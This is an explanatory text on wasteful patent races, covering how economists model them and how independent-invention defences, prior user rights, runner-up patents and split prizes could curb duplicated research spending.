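# Policy instruments for curbing wasteful races to invent first

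## How a race to invent first wastes resources, and how to tell

In a patent race, two or more firms pay for research towards the same invention, and the first to finish gets the patent. The best-known race was for the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Bell got the patent and built a company on it. Economists usually model such a race as winner-take-all, meaning that the first to finish gets the whole reward. The same reasoning applies to races for other rewards, such as a cash prize or the leading position in a new market.

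A large reward for coming first encourages firms to invent, and to do so quickly, but it can also lead them to spend more on speed and duplicated work than the earlier invention is worth to society. Economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to curb that spending. Some reduce the winner's advantage over the loser by letting independent inventors share the market, splitting a prize among several finishers, narrowing patents or requiring patent holders to license them. Others tax research, limit its inputs or have rivals coordinate their work. Some writers propose that each company developing artificial intelligence (AI) promise in advance to share any very large profits. Any of these measures can also discourage useful research, so it matters whether a given race is wasteful.

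### Three kinds of waste, and a force in the other direction

Too many firms may enter a race. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed why with a model in which identical firms each invest a sum at the start. Completion dates are random, but a larger investment makes an early one more likely. The first firm to finish wins a fixed prize. Each firm considers how spending improves its own chance of winning but ignores the harm to its rivals' chances, so each spends more than would be best for the group, and new firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit.

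The racers may also go too fast. Suppose an invention will benefit society by 24 a year, and the patent is worth 100 to whoever gets it. A firm that expects to finish a month behind its rival can pay 40 to finish a month ahead instead. Society gains only 2 from getting the invention a month sooner, but the firm gains 100, so it pays the 40. The rival then has the same reason to speed up. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition can push research beyond the socially best level, and that the market may settle on research that is too fast and takes too few risks.

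A race can also waste resources by duplicating results. If two teams solve the same problem, the second solution may add nothing to what the public has. But it can still be useful if the loser found a different technical route, or if the law includes an independent invention defence, which lets someone who made the same invention without copying use it despite another's patent. The three kinds of waste overlap. A surplus entrant's budget, for instance, often goes on a duplicate result, so adding up the three would count some of the money twice.

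Business stealing drives the excess entry. It is the part of a racer's expected gain that is taken from rivals and adds nothing for society. The term comes from *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986), which studied ordinary markets where each firm pays a fixed cost to set up. A new firm takes some of its sales from existing firms and counts them as its own gain, although those customers were already getting the product. In one of the paper's examples, with identical products, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best. Even so, the excess entry loses only about 8% of the surplus that the market could yield in the first case and about 4% in the second.

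Mankiw and Whinston also describe an effect that opposes business stealing. When products differ, a new firm adds variety that customers value at more than they pay for it. The firm ignores this extra value because it earns nothing from it. In one standard version of their model, this effect always outweighs business stealing, so too few firms enter.

Customers, imitators and later inventors all benefit from an invention in ways the inventor cannot charge for. Gilbert, in a review of research on competition and innovation, reports that studies find a higher return from research spending to society than to the firms that pay for it. This is a serious reason to be careful with any measure that makes research less profitable. But the finding is an average, so a field in which firms do too little research overall can still contain races in which five firms chase the same result.

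The economics blog IPdigIT connects the balance between useful and duplicated effort to how many good ideas a field offers. Having more inventors work on a problem makes success more likely if they have different ideas for solving it, but they mostly repeat one another's work if they all see the same idea.

### How much each racer spends

Most of the remedies work by changing what racers stand to win or lose, and a short formula gives the effect on their spending. Let the winner receive W and each loser L. The prize spread S is the difference between the two, W − L. A racer who spends x and wins with probability p can expect:

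payoff = L + p × S − x

Now suppose that a racer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so that someone who accounts for 30% of the money wins 30% of the time. Call the total X. One more unit of spending raises the racer's chance by (X − x)/X², and that extra chance is worth S times as much. The racer goes on spending until the gain from another unit just equals its cost of 1:

S × (X − x)/X² = 1

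If there are n equal racers, X is n times x, and the condition becomes:

**x = S × (n − 1)/n²**

When two racers compete for a prize of 100 and the loser gets nothing, each spends 25. With three racers, each spends about 22, and with five, each spends 16. Each racer spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises from 50 to about 67 to 80. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives the same result for contests in which the losers get nothing, and points out that total spending approaches the full value of the prize when there are many contenders.

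The loser's reward affects each racer's effort only through the spread, the gap between the winner's reward and the loser's. If the winner gets 120 and the loser 20, the spread is still 100 and two racers still spend 25 each, because each collects the 20 whether it wins or loses. But the loser's reward also affects who enters. Each of n equal racers can expect L + S/n² after costs, where L is the loser's reward and S is the spread. With two racers, that is 25 each when the loser gets nothing and 45 each when the loser gets 20. A generous consolation payment can therefore attract a third racer who would otherwise have stayed out.

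The formula is only as reliable as its assumption that chances of winning follow spending. Corchón's general version has a parameter for how strongly spending affects the outcome. If the chance of winning depends on the square root of each racer's spending, so that luck matters more, everyone spends half as much, or 12.5 each in the two-racer case. Inequality between the racers also lowers spending. By Corchón's formulas, a racer who values the prize at 100 spends about 22 against a rival who values it at 50, and the rival spends about 11. The stronger racer would spend 25 against an equal rival.

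There is a reasonable case for applying the rule to patent races. In Loury's model, a firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of total research effort multiplied by the chance that any firm has finished by then. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) formally links such races to the kind of contests Corchón surveys, which include lobbying and lawsuits.

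The formula measures effort, not welfare, so the similarity between lobbying and research races can mislead. When two companies lobby for the same licence, nearly all of the 50 they spend is a loss to society. When two laboratories spend 50 looking for a vaccine, the money may be well spent. Corchón likewise argues that a planner who cared about welfare would stop many lobbying contests but might subsidise research. The formula also gives zero spending for a single racer, because a lone contender wins with any outlay, however small, whereas a real invention always costs something. The formula can therefore show that a remedy will halve spending, but not whether that is desirable.

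### When a second laboratory should enter

The effect of a race on welfare depends on what each extra racer adds. Suppose a laboratory can pay 30 for a 60% chance of making an invention. The patent is worth 100 to the winner, and we assume for now that the invention is also worth 100 to society. The expected benefit to both the laboratory and society is 60, which exceeds the cost of 30, so the laboratory should go ahead.

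A second laboratory now considers the same project at the same cost, with an independent 60% chance of success. Both fail 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 60% to 84%. Because the invention is worth 100 to society, that increase is worth 24. The second laboratory costs 30, so its entry leaves society 6 worse off.

The second laboratory will still enter. The two laboratories have equal chances, so each can expect half of 84, or 42, which leaves a profit of 12 after costs. Of the second laboratory's 42, 24 is new value and 18 is business stealing, which is prize money the first laboratory would otherwise have won. Both laboratories succeed 36% of the time, and the second gets there first in half of those cases. The first laboratory's expected prize therefore falls by 18, from 60 to 42.

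If the invention is worth 200 to society while the patent still brings its owner 100, the second laboratory should enter, because it adds 24% of 200, or 48, at a cost of 30. Its entry breaks even for society when the invention is worth 125, so the second laboratory is wasteful whenever the winner captures more than 80% of the invention's value to society.

A third laboratory would also enter, because its equal share of the prize is worth 31.2, just above its cost. It raises the chance of success from 84% to 93.6%, so society gains 9.6 from it when the invention is worth 100 and 19.2 when it is worth 200. Both gains are less than its cost, so the third laboratory is wasteful even in the case where the second was worthwhile. A fourth could expect only about 24 and would not enter.

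Much of this depends on the assumption that the laboratories succeed or fail independently. They will tend to succeed or fail together if they follow the same approach, but if they follow different ones, the second may work in just the cases where the first fails. The table varies only how the two laboratories' outcomes are related, and keeps the cost of 30, the 60% chance of success and the prize of 100.

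| How the two projects are related | Added chance that someone succeeds | Second laboratory's expected prize | Of which business stealing | Social value above which it should enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach: both succeed or both fail | 0 points | 30 | 30 | None |
| Independent of each other | 24 points | 42 | 18 | 125 |
| As different as possible | 40 points | 50 | 10 | 75 |

In the top row, the second laboratory breaks even, but everything it earns comes from what the first would have earned. In the bottom row, the second laboratory should enter even when the winner captures the full value of the invention.

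### A check to make before acting

An extra racer, or an extra round of spending by an existing one, is worthwhile if the added chance of success and the time saved are together worth more to society than the money spent. The example suggests three facts to find out for this comparison before anyone tries to slow a real race.

The more likely rivals are to succeed at nearly the same time, the less society would lose if one of them dropped out. Signs of this include rivals using the same methods and data, and runners-up in past races often arriving soon after the winner. The number of competitors is a poor guide, since ten laboratories trying ten different approaches may duplicate less work than two trying the same one.

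Whether a race is wasteful also depends on how much sooner it produces the invention. The laboratory example left out time, and including it can reverse the conclusion. If the second laboratory's entry also brought the invention forward by an average of six months, and each year of use was worth 20 to society, its contribution would rise from 24 to 34, more than its cost of 30. A month gained on a vaccine in an epidemic may be worth a great deal to society, while a month gained on a slightly better camera mount is worth almost nothing, though the patent may be just as valuable to its owner.

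The share of the value that the winner captures is the hardest to estimate, because the rest goes to others without any payment that could be measured. The share is large when a firm has a strong patent and can charge each customer close to the most they would pay, and small when others can soon build on the idea or work around it. When the share is small, cutting the reward does more good than harm only if business stealing is very large.

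A race between AI developers may do further harm if haste raises the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. In that case, even a developer that passes this check may do damage.

### What patent filings reveal

Evidence on the first of these facts was long scarce, because the loser of a patent race usually leaves no patent to find. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, instead identified races from patent examiners' rejections. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, so two firms can each file for the same invention without knowing of the other. An examiner later rejects the overlapping claims in the second application and cites the first. Thompson and Kuhn searched the text of 4.2 million examiners' letters for such rejections, and counted two applications as a race if the firms had filed them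 within 18 months of each other.

By this measure, 10–11% of all patents were in races. The share was 15.7% in computing, 13% in communications and 4.9% in biotechnology. An advantage of the method is that an expert decided at the time that the two inventions were the same. But it misses every race in which a rival gave up before filing, and it includes firms that did not know they were racing. These firms duplicated each other's work, but they cannot have sped up in response to a rival they did not know about.

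The gap between fields is hard to interpret for the same reason. In *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), a summary of the study for the patent law site IPWatchdog, Thompson notes that patents are usually considered weaker in computing than in biotechnology. Biotechnology firms may also avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a line of research, because they don't want to pay for expensive medical trials and end up without a patent. A low count of races could then mean that the threat of losing drove rivals away early, possibly after they had spent a lot.

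About two thirds of the losers still got a patent, though with narrower claims, whereas the models assume that losers get nothing. Thompson and Kuhn describe the usual outcome as "winner takes more" in their 2019 conference slides. In the spending formula, the loser's reward is above zero, so the prize spread is smaller than the full value of the winner's patent.

To find out how winning affects a firm's later work, Thompson and Kuhn compared only applications filed within six months of each other. They argue that in so short a time, an attorney's illness could decide who files first, so winners and losers should otherwise be alike. The records support this fairly well, since the hundred firms with the most patents won and lost these close races about as often as coin tosses would predict. Among applications filed this close together, 32.8% of losers abandoned theirs, against 17.9% of winners.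 Thompson writes in a summary that losers were almost three times as likely to abandon an invention, which fits the looser 18-month sample, where the figures were 33% and about 12%.

Winners also did 14% more follow-up research than losers, and it stayed closer to the original invention. Losers tended to move to neighbouring problems or look for a way around the winner's patent. The 14% figure is based on how often firms cited their own earlier patents, which is only a rough measure of research, and it covers only races in which both sides ended up with a patent. Thompson and Kuhn think the true effect is larger, because the data leave out the losers who fared worst.

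They found no effect on research spending or profits at the level of the whole firm, which is unsurprising when a large company wins and loses many races at once. Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, proposes instead that losing leads a firm to pursue more innovation than winning does, because of its managers' concerns. Both ideas can be right, since a firm may drop the losing project and work harder on others.

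None of these results measures waste. Thompson and Kuhn do not know what each firm spent on the contested invention or what the invention was worth to the public. The winner's extra follow-up work may add to the total, or it may replace work the loser would have done. When a loser invents around a patent, the public may get a useful alternative or an expensive copy. Racing firms spend 9% more on research per employee than patenting firms in general, according to the slides, but a firm with more research under way would be in more races even if racing did not affect its budget.

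Filing dates give a rough estimate of how much sooner an invention came because of the first filer. In April 2005 Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart, and Pacesetter filed overlapping claims eight months later. Without Cardiac Pacemakers, the public would probably have had the shared part of the invention about eight months later, assuming Pacesetter would have worked as fast without a rival. By comparison, a US patent can last 20 years from filing.

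## Letting independent inventors share the market

Under US law, a firm that files for a patent a few months after a rival has filed for the same invention usually cannot use the invention without the rival's permission, even if it did all the research itself. Copyright law lets an author publish a work that happens to match someone else's, and trade secret law lets a firm use a rival's secret process if it worked the process out on its own. Maurer and Scotchmer (1998), in *The Independent-Invention Defense in Intellectual Property*, argue that patent law should make the same exception for independent inventors. Liivak (2010), in *Rethinking the Concept of Exclusion in Patent Law*, recounts that Judge Learned Hand had already told a US Senate subcommittee in the 1950s that a patent should stop only those who had copied the inventor.

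If the winner of a close race had to compete with the runner-up, winning would be less profitable, so firms would have less reason to race. Buyers would also pay lower prices. The main dispute is over how much useful research this would discourage along with the wasteful kind.

### Who qualifies, by when and with what proof

The proposals differ most in how late a second inventor may finish. Maurer and Scotchmer's version of the independent invention defence is the widest. It would let a firm start work after a rival had received the patent and use the result freely, as long as the firm did not copy.

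Vermont (2006), in *Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement*, would require the second inventor to have had the idea and made it work before receiving notice of the first invention. Notice can be a direct message explaining how to make the invention, or a publication that explains this and that people in the field would likely see. A published patent application or a talk at an open conference would count, but a week's posting on an obscure web page would not.

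A prior user right lets a business keep using an invention that it was using before someone else applied to patent it. A runner-up patent, proposed by Henry (2010) in *Runner‐up Patents*, would give a share of the patent itself to anyone who makes the same discovery within a set period after the first inventor.

| Rule | Who qualifies | Deadline | Main thing to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad independent invention defence | Anyone who repeats the invention without copying | Any time during the patent's life | That the research team had no access to the patent |
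| Defence with a cut-off at notice | Anyone who independently has the idea and makes it work | Before notice of the first invention | A working version before that date |
| US prior user right | A business already using the invention in good faith | At least a year before the patent application, or before the patent holder's own earlier disclosure | Commercial use, by clear and convincing evidence |
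| Runner-up patent | A later inventor | Within a set period after the first discovery | The date of the later discovery |

Only the prior user right is current US law, under Section 273 of the U.S. Code's *Title 35 (Patents)*. It covers manufacturing and other commercial processes, and the machines and materials businesses use in them. The user must not have got the invention from the patent holder. The user cannot license the right to others, and can pass it to a buyer only along with the whole business or product line. The right generally does not apply to inventions that belonged to a university when they were made. A firm that raises the right as a defence without a reasonable basis, and loses, may have to pay the patent holder's legal fees.

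These limits exclude nearly all the losers of close races. A firm that finishes its research after a rival has filed cannot have been using the invention commercially a year before the filing. The right mostly helps a business that had the invention first and kept it secret.

Even those businesses seldom rely on the defence. Congress extended it from business methods to most commercial processes in 2011, when it changed the law to give patents to the first inventor to file instead of the first to invent. Lemley (2025), in *Where Are All the Prior Art Users in Patent Cases?*, searched for court decisions from the next fourteen years and found only four that considered the substance of the expanded defence. It failed in three: one defendant had used only a pump that formed part of the patented system, another's prototypes lacked some of the patented features, and the third had not been controlled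 by the earlier user at the relevant time. In the fourth, a dispute between Pavemetrics and Tetra Tech, the court applied the defence as one reason for refusing a preliminary injunction.

Lemley considers other explanations for the small number, such as the difficulty of detecting secret use, but mostly blames the limits Congress set. The US record therefore provides little evidence about how a wider defence would affect races.

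### How the threat of a second invention lowers the price

Maurer and Scotchmer don't expect many firms to repeat someone else's research. They argue that the patent holder would license the invention to other firms so that they don't repeat the research, and that competition from the licensees would lower the price.

Suppose a product costs 2 a unit to make, and the number of units buyers want is 10 minus the price. A patent holder with no competitors would maximize its profit by charging 6, selling 4 units for a profit of 16. A rival could repeat the research for 4. If both firms then sold the product, each choosing its output based on the other's, the price would fall to about 4.7 and each firm would make a profit of about 7.1 before research costs. The rival would go ahead because this is well above the 4 it would spend on research.

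The patent holder can do better by licensing one other firm first, for a flat fee. The price still falls to about 4.7, but the patent holder now collects the licensee's 7.1 as well as its own, or about 14.2 in all. A third firm that repeated the research would push the price down further and earn only 4, which would just cover its cost, so it has no reason to try. The licensee will accept a fee equal to its whole profit, because if it refused, another firm would take the licence and it would become the third firm, with nothing to gain from entering.

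In this example the price has fallen by more than a fifth, nobody has repeated the research, and the patent holder still earns over three times what the research cost. If the research had cost only 1, the patent holder would have needed five licensees to keep others out. The price would have fallen to about 3.1, and the patent holder's earnings to about 7.8. The inventor therefore earns less when the research costs less, which does not happen with an ordinary patent.

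This works only if a second invention costs about as much as the first. If rivals could repeat the work cheaply, the patent holder would have to let the price fall too low to recover its own spending. Maurer and Scotchmer allow the second invention to cost somewhat less than the first, because the patent holder earns more than a firm that repeats the research.

Vermont's more basic objection is that a rival threatening to repeat an invention must know enough about it to want it, but not enough to copy it. This is impossible with most patented inventions, because the patent describes how to make them and buyers can take the product apart. Vermont concludes that the argument applies much better to trade secrets, such as a factory process that leaves no trace in the finished goods, than to patents.

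Maurer and Scotchmer suggest that inventors prove their independence with a "clean room", as software companies do to show that they have not copied. Managers describe in writing what a product should do, and engineers with no access to the patent try to build it. Knowing that someone has already succeeded may help the engineers, as it would have helped a country trying to build an atomic bomb. But Maurer and Scotchmer argue that in most fields everyone already knows the product is possible, and the expensive part is avoiding dead ends. They also suggest keeping patents sealed until they expire, which would make independence easier to prove but would prevent other inventors from learning from them for up to twenty years.

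When several firms race, Maurer and Scotchmer expect the defence to keep some of them out. With the same numbers as before, four firms would enter a winner-take-all race, since each could expect a quarter of the monopoly profit of 16. With the defence, only three would enter, because three sellers earn 4 each and a fourth would reduce that to about 2.6. Total research spending falls from 16 to 12, and the price from 6 to 4.

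In this model, every firm that pays for the research succeeds, and all finish at the same time, so any research beyond one firm's is wasted by assumption. Maurer and Scotchmer warn that if larger rewards bring inventions sooner, the defence could cause harmful delays that their model cannot show.

### When both firms succeed

Shapiro (2005), in *Prior User Rights*, studies the same question with a model in which research can fail. Two firms each decide how much to spend, and spending more raises the chance of success. If only one succeeds, it gets a monopoly for the life of the patent. If both succeed, each has an even chance of the monopoly under winner-take-all, while under sharing both may sell the product. Shapiro treats the two successes as simultaneous, so a prior user right and an independent invention defence are equivalent in this model.

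Sharing lowers the price when both firms succeed, but it also gives them less reason to try. Shapiro compares these effects using deadweight loss, the value lost when a high price prevents sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. In the example with a price of 6, the monopolist earns 16 and the deadweight loss is 8, or half a unit for each unit of profit. With two sellers, the combined profit is about 14.2 and the deadweight loss about 3.6, or a quarter of a unit for each unit of profit. Sharing the market therefore halves the deadweight loss for each unit of profit that rewards the inventors.

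Shapiro proves that strengthening the second inventor's rights raises welfare exactly when this ratio is lower with two sellers than with one. He assumes that lawmakers have chosen the best patent length. If patents in some field are already too short to pay for the research, reducing the reward further could do harm even when the ratio is lower with two sellers.

In the entry example from the last section, two laboratories can each pay 30 for a 60% chance at a patent worth 100. Under winner-take-all, the second laboratory can expect to earn 42, which is more than its cost of 30, so it enters. With sharing, it still earns 100 in the 24% of cases where it alone succeeds, which adds 24 to its expected earnings. The rest of its expected earnings depends on what each laboratory earns in the 36% of cases where both succeed.

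If competition is fierce and each laboratory earns 15 when both invent, the second laboratory can expect to earn 24 + 5.4 = 29.4. This is less than its cost of 30, so it stays out. Society gains 6 from its absence if the invention is worth 100, but loses 18 if the invention is worth 200.

If each laboratory earns 25 when both succeed, the second can expect 33 and enters. Together they then earn 50, where a monopolist would have earned 100. Buyers keep the other 50, and gain a little more because some people can now afford the product. The second laboratory stays out if each would earn less than about 16.7.

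Milder competition would hardly affect the second laboratory's decision. In the pricing example, each of two sellers earned about 44% of the monopoly profit. At that rate, the second laboratory can expect 40, almost as much as under winner-take-all. But if each of three sellers earns a quarter of the monopoly profit, as in the same example, a third laboratory's expected prize falls from 31.2 to about 28, so it would stay out. The last section found that the third laboratory was wasteful even when the invention was worth 200, so in this case the defence prevents wasteful entry.

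Mungan's *Economics of the Independent Invention Defense under Incomplete Information* (2012) analyses a model of the same kind. When success is very likely, both firms do the research under either rule, and sharing simply lowers the price. When success is less likely, the defence may keep one firm out, and whether this benefits society depends on what the invention is worth. In one example, research costs 3, the patent is worth 8 and the chance of success is 50%. Keeping the second firm out benefits society if the invention is worth 11, but not if it is worth 40.

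Two successful laboratories could also undo the defence's effect by agreement. If one paid the other 50 to leave the market, the payer would regain its monopoly and each would end up with 50. Before the race, the second laboratory could then expect 42 again, so it would enter as before and buyers would gain nothing. The U.S. Code bars most transfers of the prior user right but allows transfers to the patent owner. For sharing to work, competition authorities would have to stop such deals.

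Sharing may also encourage firms to try different approaches. A firm earns less if its rival also succeeds, so it has more reason to choose a method that could work when the rival's fails, which makes its research less likely to be wasted. In a model where firms choose between approaches, Shapiro finds that at least some sharing is always worthwhile. But if competition would wipe out nearly all profit, firms might choose methods that are unlikely to work merely because no one else is trying them.

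Shapiro and Vermont both argue that sharing the market cuts rewards mainly where they are too high. Suppose half of all projects are easy and half are hard, and each of two laboratories has an 80% chance of succeeding at an easy project and a 20% chance at a hard one. Both succeed in 64% of easy projects and 4% of hard ones, so when both make the same invention, the odds are 16 to 1 that the project was easy. Only one succeeds in 32% of projects of either kind, so a single success is no evidence of how hard the project was.

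But even a drug trial that nearly always succeeds can be very expensive, and the firms may have expected barely enough profit to justify it. Two successes are therefore good evidence that the research was likely to work, but weaker evidence that the patent was worth much more than the research cost.

### Waiting for a rival to finish first

In Shapiro's model each firm has only one chance. Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, object that if the law lets a later inventor share the market, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first, which turns the race into a waiting game. The firm that waited may also spend money repeating an invention the public already has.

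A numerical example shows both problems. Suppose the winner of a race would earn 100 alone, but the loser can still finish for another 20 and share the market, with each then earning 45. The loser gains 25 after its extra cost, so the prize spread is only 20, compared with 100 under winner-take-all. By the spending formula from the last section, two racers would each spend 5 on winning instead of 25. If the race was wasteful, most of that reduction is a saving. But society also loses whatever the extra speed was worth, and the loser spends 20 on a duplicate. If the winner's success makes it obvious which method works, the loser might finish for only 2. The spread would then be 2, and neither racer would have much reason to hurry.

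Franzoni and Denicolò (2011), in *Rewarding Innovation Efficiently*, call the loser's share a "consolation prize". Shapiro judges sharing by comparing deadweight loss with profit, and they argue that such tests must be corrected for the prize's effect on the incentive to innovate. Maurer and Scotchmer's model largely avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited number of possible entrants. Firms that want a licence then bid away all the profit from it, so the loser has nothing to wait for. The incentive to wait therefore matters most when only a few firms can make the invention.

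When they include these effects, Denicolò and Franzoni find winner-take-all better in a broad set of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries. In a related paper, *Rewarding innovation efficiently* (2011), they favour strong exclusive rights when three conditions hold: possible imitators would compete only weakly, the invention attracts large research investments, and little knowledge spills over from one firm's research to another's.

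These conditions fit the example. When competition is weak, a second seller hardly lowers the price, so buyers gain little while the loser of the race still earns a large profit. When little knowledge spills over, the loser has to pay for most of the research again, and this duplication wastes more when the investment is larger.

The disagreement with Shapiro is sharpest over weak competition. Shapiro finds full sharing most clearly desirable when competition is not too fierce, because inventors then keep most of their reward. But the large profit a firm can earn under mild competition also makes waiting attractive. Which effect matters more depends on whether a firm can still catch up after a rival has succeeded.

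Vermont's cut-off at notice answers much of this objection. A firm that waits until a rival publishes can no longer share the market, so it earns nothing by repeating the invention. If only one loser in four in the numerical example could finish before notice, and the others gave up without spending the extra 20, the winner could expect about 86 and the loser about 6, a spread of 80. Each racer would then spend 20 on winning, so most of the incentive to be first would survive.

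The cut-off is less effective against a firm that hears of a rival's success before the details are public. Only a disclosure that explains how to make the invention counts as notice, so a firm that hears a rumour or sees a product announcement may still have time for a hurried second effort, which would be wasteful but legal. Vermont considers four objections to the defence, including that it could worsen some races, and finds none especially troubling.

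A winner could also publish at once to shut its rivals out. This has benefits, because the public learns of the invention sooner and rivals can stop duplicating the work. But if every winner did it, few runners-up would qualify, and the race would again be nearly winner-take-all.

Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, which gives runners-up time to finish. Vermont notes that applicants who give up foreign protection can delay publication until the patent is granted, which takes around three years. Thompson and Kuhn found that about a tenth of US patents were involved in races, which gives a rough idea of how often the defence might apply. But some runners-up never file, and some winners would publish early to avoid sharing the market.

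The law would set the deadline for a runner-up patent. If two firms were eight months apart, as Cardiac Pacemakers and Pacesetter were, the later one would share the patent under a twelve-month period but not under a six-month one. The winner could not shorten the period by publishing, which makes the rule harder to evade than Vermont's. But if the period continued after publication, rivals could use what they read to finish in time, and the courts would have to decide who had copied.

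Henry argues that runner-up patents would increase welfare under very general conditions. In the working-paper version of *Runner-Up Patents*, Henry accepts that they may weaken the incentive to do research, but finds that the benefits of competition would outweigh this. Henry proposes that lawmakers set the period in which runners-up can qualify together with the length and breadth of the patent, since each affects the inventor's reward. A period close to zero would be almost the same as winner-take-all. A longer period would give a firm more time to wait for a rival to succeed and then catch up, which would strengthen Denicolò and Franzoni's objection.

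### Proving that nobody copied

A firm that has read a rival's patent can claim to have had the idea already. Liivak reports that some critics of the defence doubt whether courts could tell honest claims from false ones.

Maurer and Scotchmer replied in 1998 that US courts already decided who had invented something first, a question just as open to fraud. According to Lemley, a court had to establish when each side had formed a definite idea, when it had made the idea work, and whether it had kept working on it in between. The inventor's word usually needed supporting evidence, such as laboratory notebooks, correspondence or prototypes. These disputes were expensive, and the 2011 reform removed most of them. Maurer and Scotchmer were right that courts could decide such questions, but a new defence for independent inventors would bring back some of the expense.

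How much a court would have to investigate depends on the deadline for independent invention. Under the broad defence, it might have to decide whether anyone on a research team had seen a patent that had been public for years. Clean rooms make this easier, and Maurer and Scotchmer expect firms to run them strictly, since even a small irregularity could persuade a jury to rule against a firm and cost it its whole investment. With a cut-off at notice, the court mainly needs to determine whether the firm had a working version by a certain date.

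Patent records would often supply that date. In the races that Thompson and Kuhn identified, the losing firm had described the invention in its own application, usually before it could have read the winner's. The firm could still have got the idea from a leak or an employee who changed jobs, but the court would not have to rely on the loser's memory. A firm that never files would need other dated records. It might also prefer to keep its work secret, and Shapiro considers such secrecy the main drawback of prior user rights. Vermont would therefore deny the defence to a first inventor who had chosen secrecy over a patent.

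Liivak compared the present patent system with one that forbids only copying, and could not conclude which would be cheaper to run. Firms now pay lawyers to search for patents that might cover a product before they launch it, and Vermont expects an independent invention defence to save a modest part of that expense.

The present rule may also encourage firms to file more patents. Thompson reports in an IPWatchdog summary of the race study that firms in fields with many races patent 53% more and seem to file in smaller steps. If runners-up could keep using their own work, firms might have less need to file this way. But these fields may produce more inventions anyway, so the 53% figure does not show how much of the filing comes from fear of losing.

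### Inventions that would no longer pay

Sharing does not reduce the reward of a firm that has no close rival, but firms have to decide whether to start research before they know whether they have one. Suppose the research in the laboratory example costs 48 instead of 30, and a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that a rival is working on the same problem. Under winner-take-all, it can expect 60 if it is alone and 42 if it is not, an average of 51, so it goes ahead.

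If sharing would leave each laboratory with 25 when both succeed, the two figures are 60 and 33. Their average, 46.5, is less than the cost, so the laboratory stays out. If its rival makes the same calculation, no one does the research, even though either could have expected a profit of 12 by working alone.

Mungan finds the same effect in a model where each firm knows its own chance of success but not its rival's. The defence leads to fewer inventions, and welfare may rise or fall. Welfare is more likely to rise when buyers gain a lot from competition. Mungan adds that the data needed to tell exactly when the defence is better are extremely hard to find.

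Vermont expects the defence to prevent few inventions. It mostly affects inventions that attract more than one inventor, and these are usually profitable enough to remain worth pursuing after a moderate cut in profit. A small price cut also reduces the inventor's profit only slightly. In a simple model Vermont cites, lowering a monopolist's price by 10% reduces its profit by only 1% but reduces the social cost of the monopoly by 19%. Research also tends to get cheaper with time, so weaker protection may postpone an invention instead of preventing it. But as Vermont acknowledges, some inventions are worth vastly more to society than to the inventor, and postponing something like the polio vaccine could lead to many deaths.

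The risk is greatest where research is expensive and expected profits are thin, as they may be for a drug that needs long medical trials. Thompson and Kuhn counted fewer than one biotechnology patent in twenty as part of a race, so biotechnology companies would seldom have to share the market. But a company choosing which trial to pay for would still have to allow for the possibility, and even a small chance of sharing could stop a project that would barely cover its costs.

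## Splitting a prize among several finishers

Sharing a patented market changes the rewards of a race indirectly, through competition between the finishers. A company or foundation that offers a cash prize can set the reward for each place directly, as can an employer that sets bonuses. Scientists do something similar when they decide which papers to publish and cite.

Each of two racers spends a quarter of the prize spread, the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes, under the spending formula. If a sponsor gives away 100 in total, each racer spends 25 when the winner gets everything, 12.5 when the split is 75/25, and 5 when it is 60/40. But a smaller spread discourages useful effort as well as wasteful effort, so a 60/40 split suits a result that isn't urgent.

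### How many places to reward, and how close behind

The effect of a second prize depends on the number of racers. Suppose a third racer joins, and the two who miss first place compete for second, each with a chance that again equals its share of the two racers' combined spending. The last column of the table assumes that third place pays nothing.

| Split between first and second | Each of two racers spends | Total for two racers | Total for three racers |
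|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| 75/25 | 12.5 | 25 | 54 |
| 60/40 | 5 | 10 | 47 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 42 |

A second prize makes losing less bad when there are only two racers, because the loser receives it. If there are three racers, one of them receives nothing, and all three spend to avoid that outcome.

A second prize can also attract a third racer. Suppose entry costs 15. If the winner takes the whole prize, two racers enter, because each can expect 25 before the entry cost. A third would reduce this to 11, so it stays out, and total spending including entry costs is 80. Under a 60/40 split, three racers can expect about 18 each, so all three enter and the race becomes more wasteful, with total spending of about 92.

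The sponsor could prevent this by inviting only two teams. It could also reward third place. Prizes of 50, 30 and 20 would cut three teams' research spending to about 22. But a team could then collect 20 for doing nothing, so the sponsor would have to require a finished result or proof of serious work. Requiring a finished result means paying for duplicates, which makes sense mainly where a second result is a useful check on the first.

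A deadline for runners-up limits duplication but weakens the effect of the second prize. Suppose a prize of 100 is split 75/25 if the runner-up finishes in time and otherwise goes entirely to the winner. If only half of runners-up meet the deadline, the winner can expect 87.5 and the loser 12.5, so the spread is 75 and each racer spends about 19, compared with 12.5 without a deadline. A runner-up close to the deadline also has a new reason to rush. A longer period avoids this but makes it more attractive to wait for a rival to succeed, a problem Denicolò and Franzoni warned about in shared markets.

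### Making the winner compensate the losers

In 1982 the economist Dale Mortensen proposed that the winner pay each loser what the loser's place in the race was worth just before the finish. That value is the prize money the loser could still expect to win, minus the cost of the research it would still have to do.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 both to the winner and to society, and each of two racers has a place in the race worth 30. When one finishes, the invention arrives but both places lose their value, so the two racers together gain a net 40. Under winner-take-all, the winner gives up its place worth 30 and receives 100, for a net gain of 70. The extra 30 is business stealing, because it comes from the rival's lost place. If the winner has to pay the rival 30, its net gain falls to 40, the same as the joint gain, which gives it the right incentive to speed up. The payment leaves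 the loser neither better nor worse off, so it has no reason to fear a rival's success or to wait for it.

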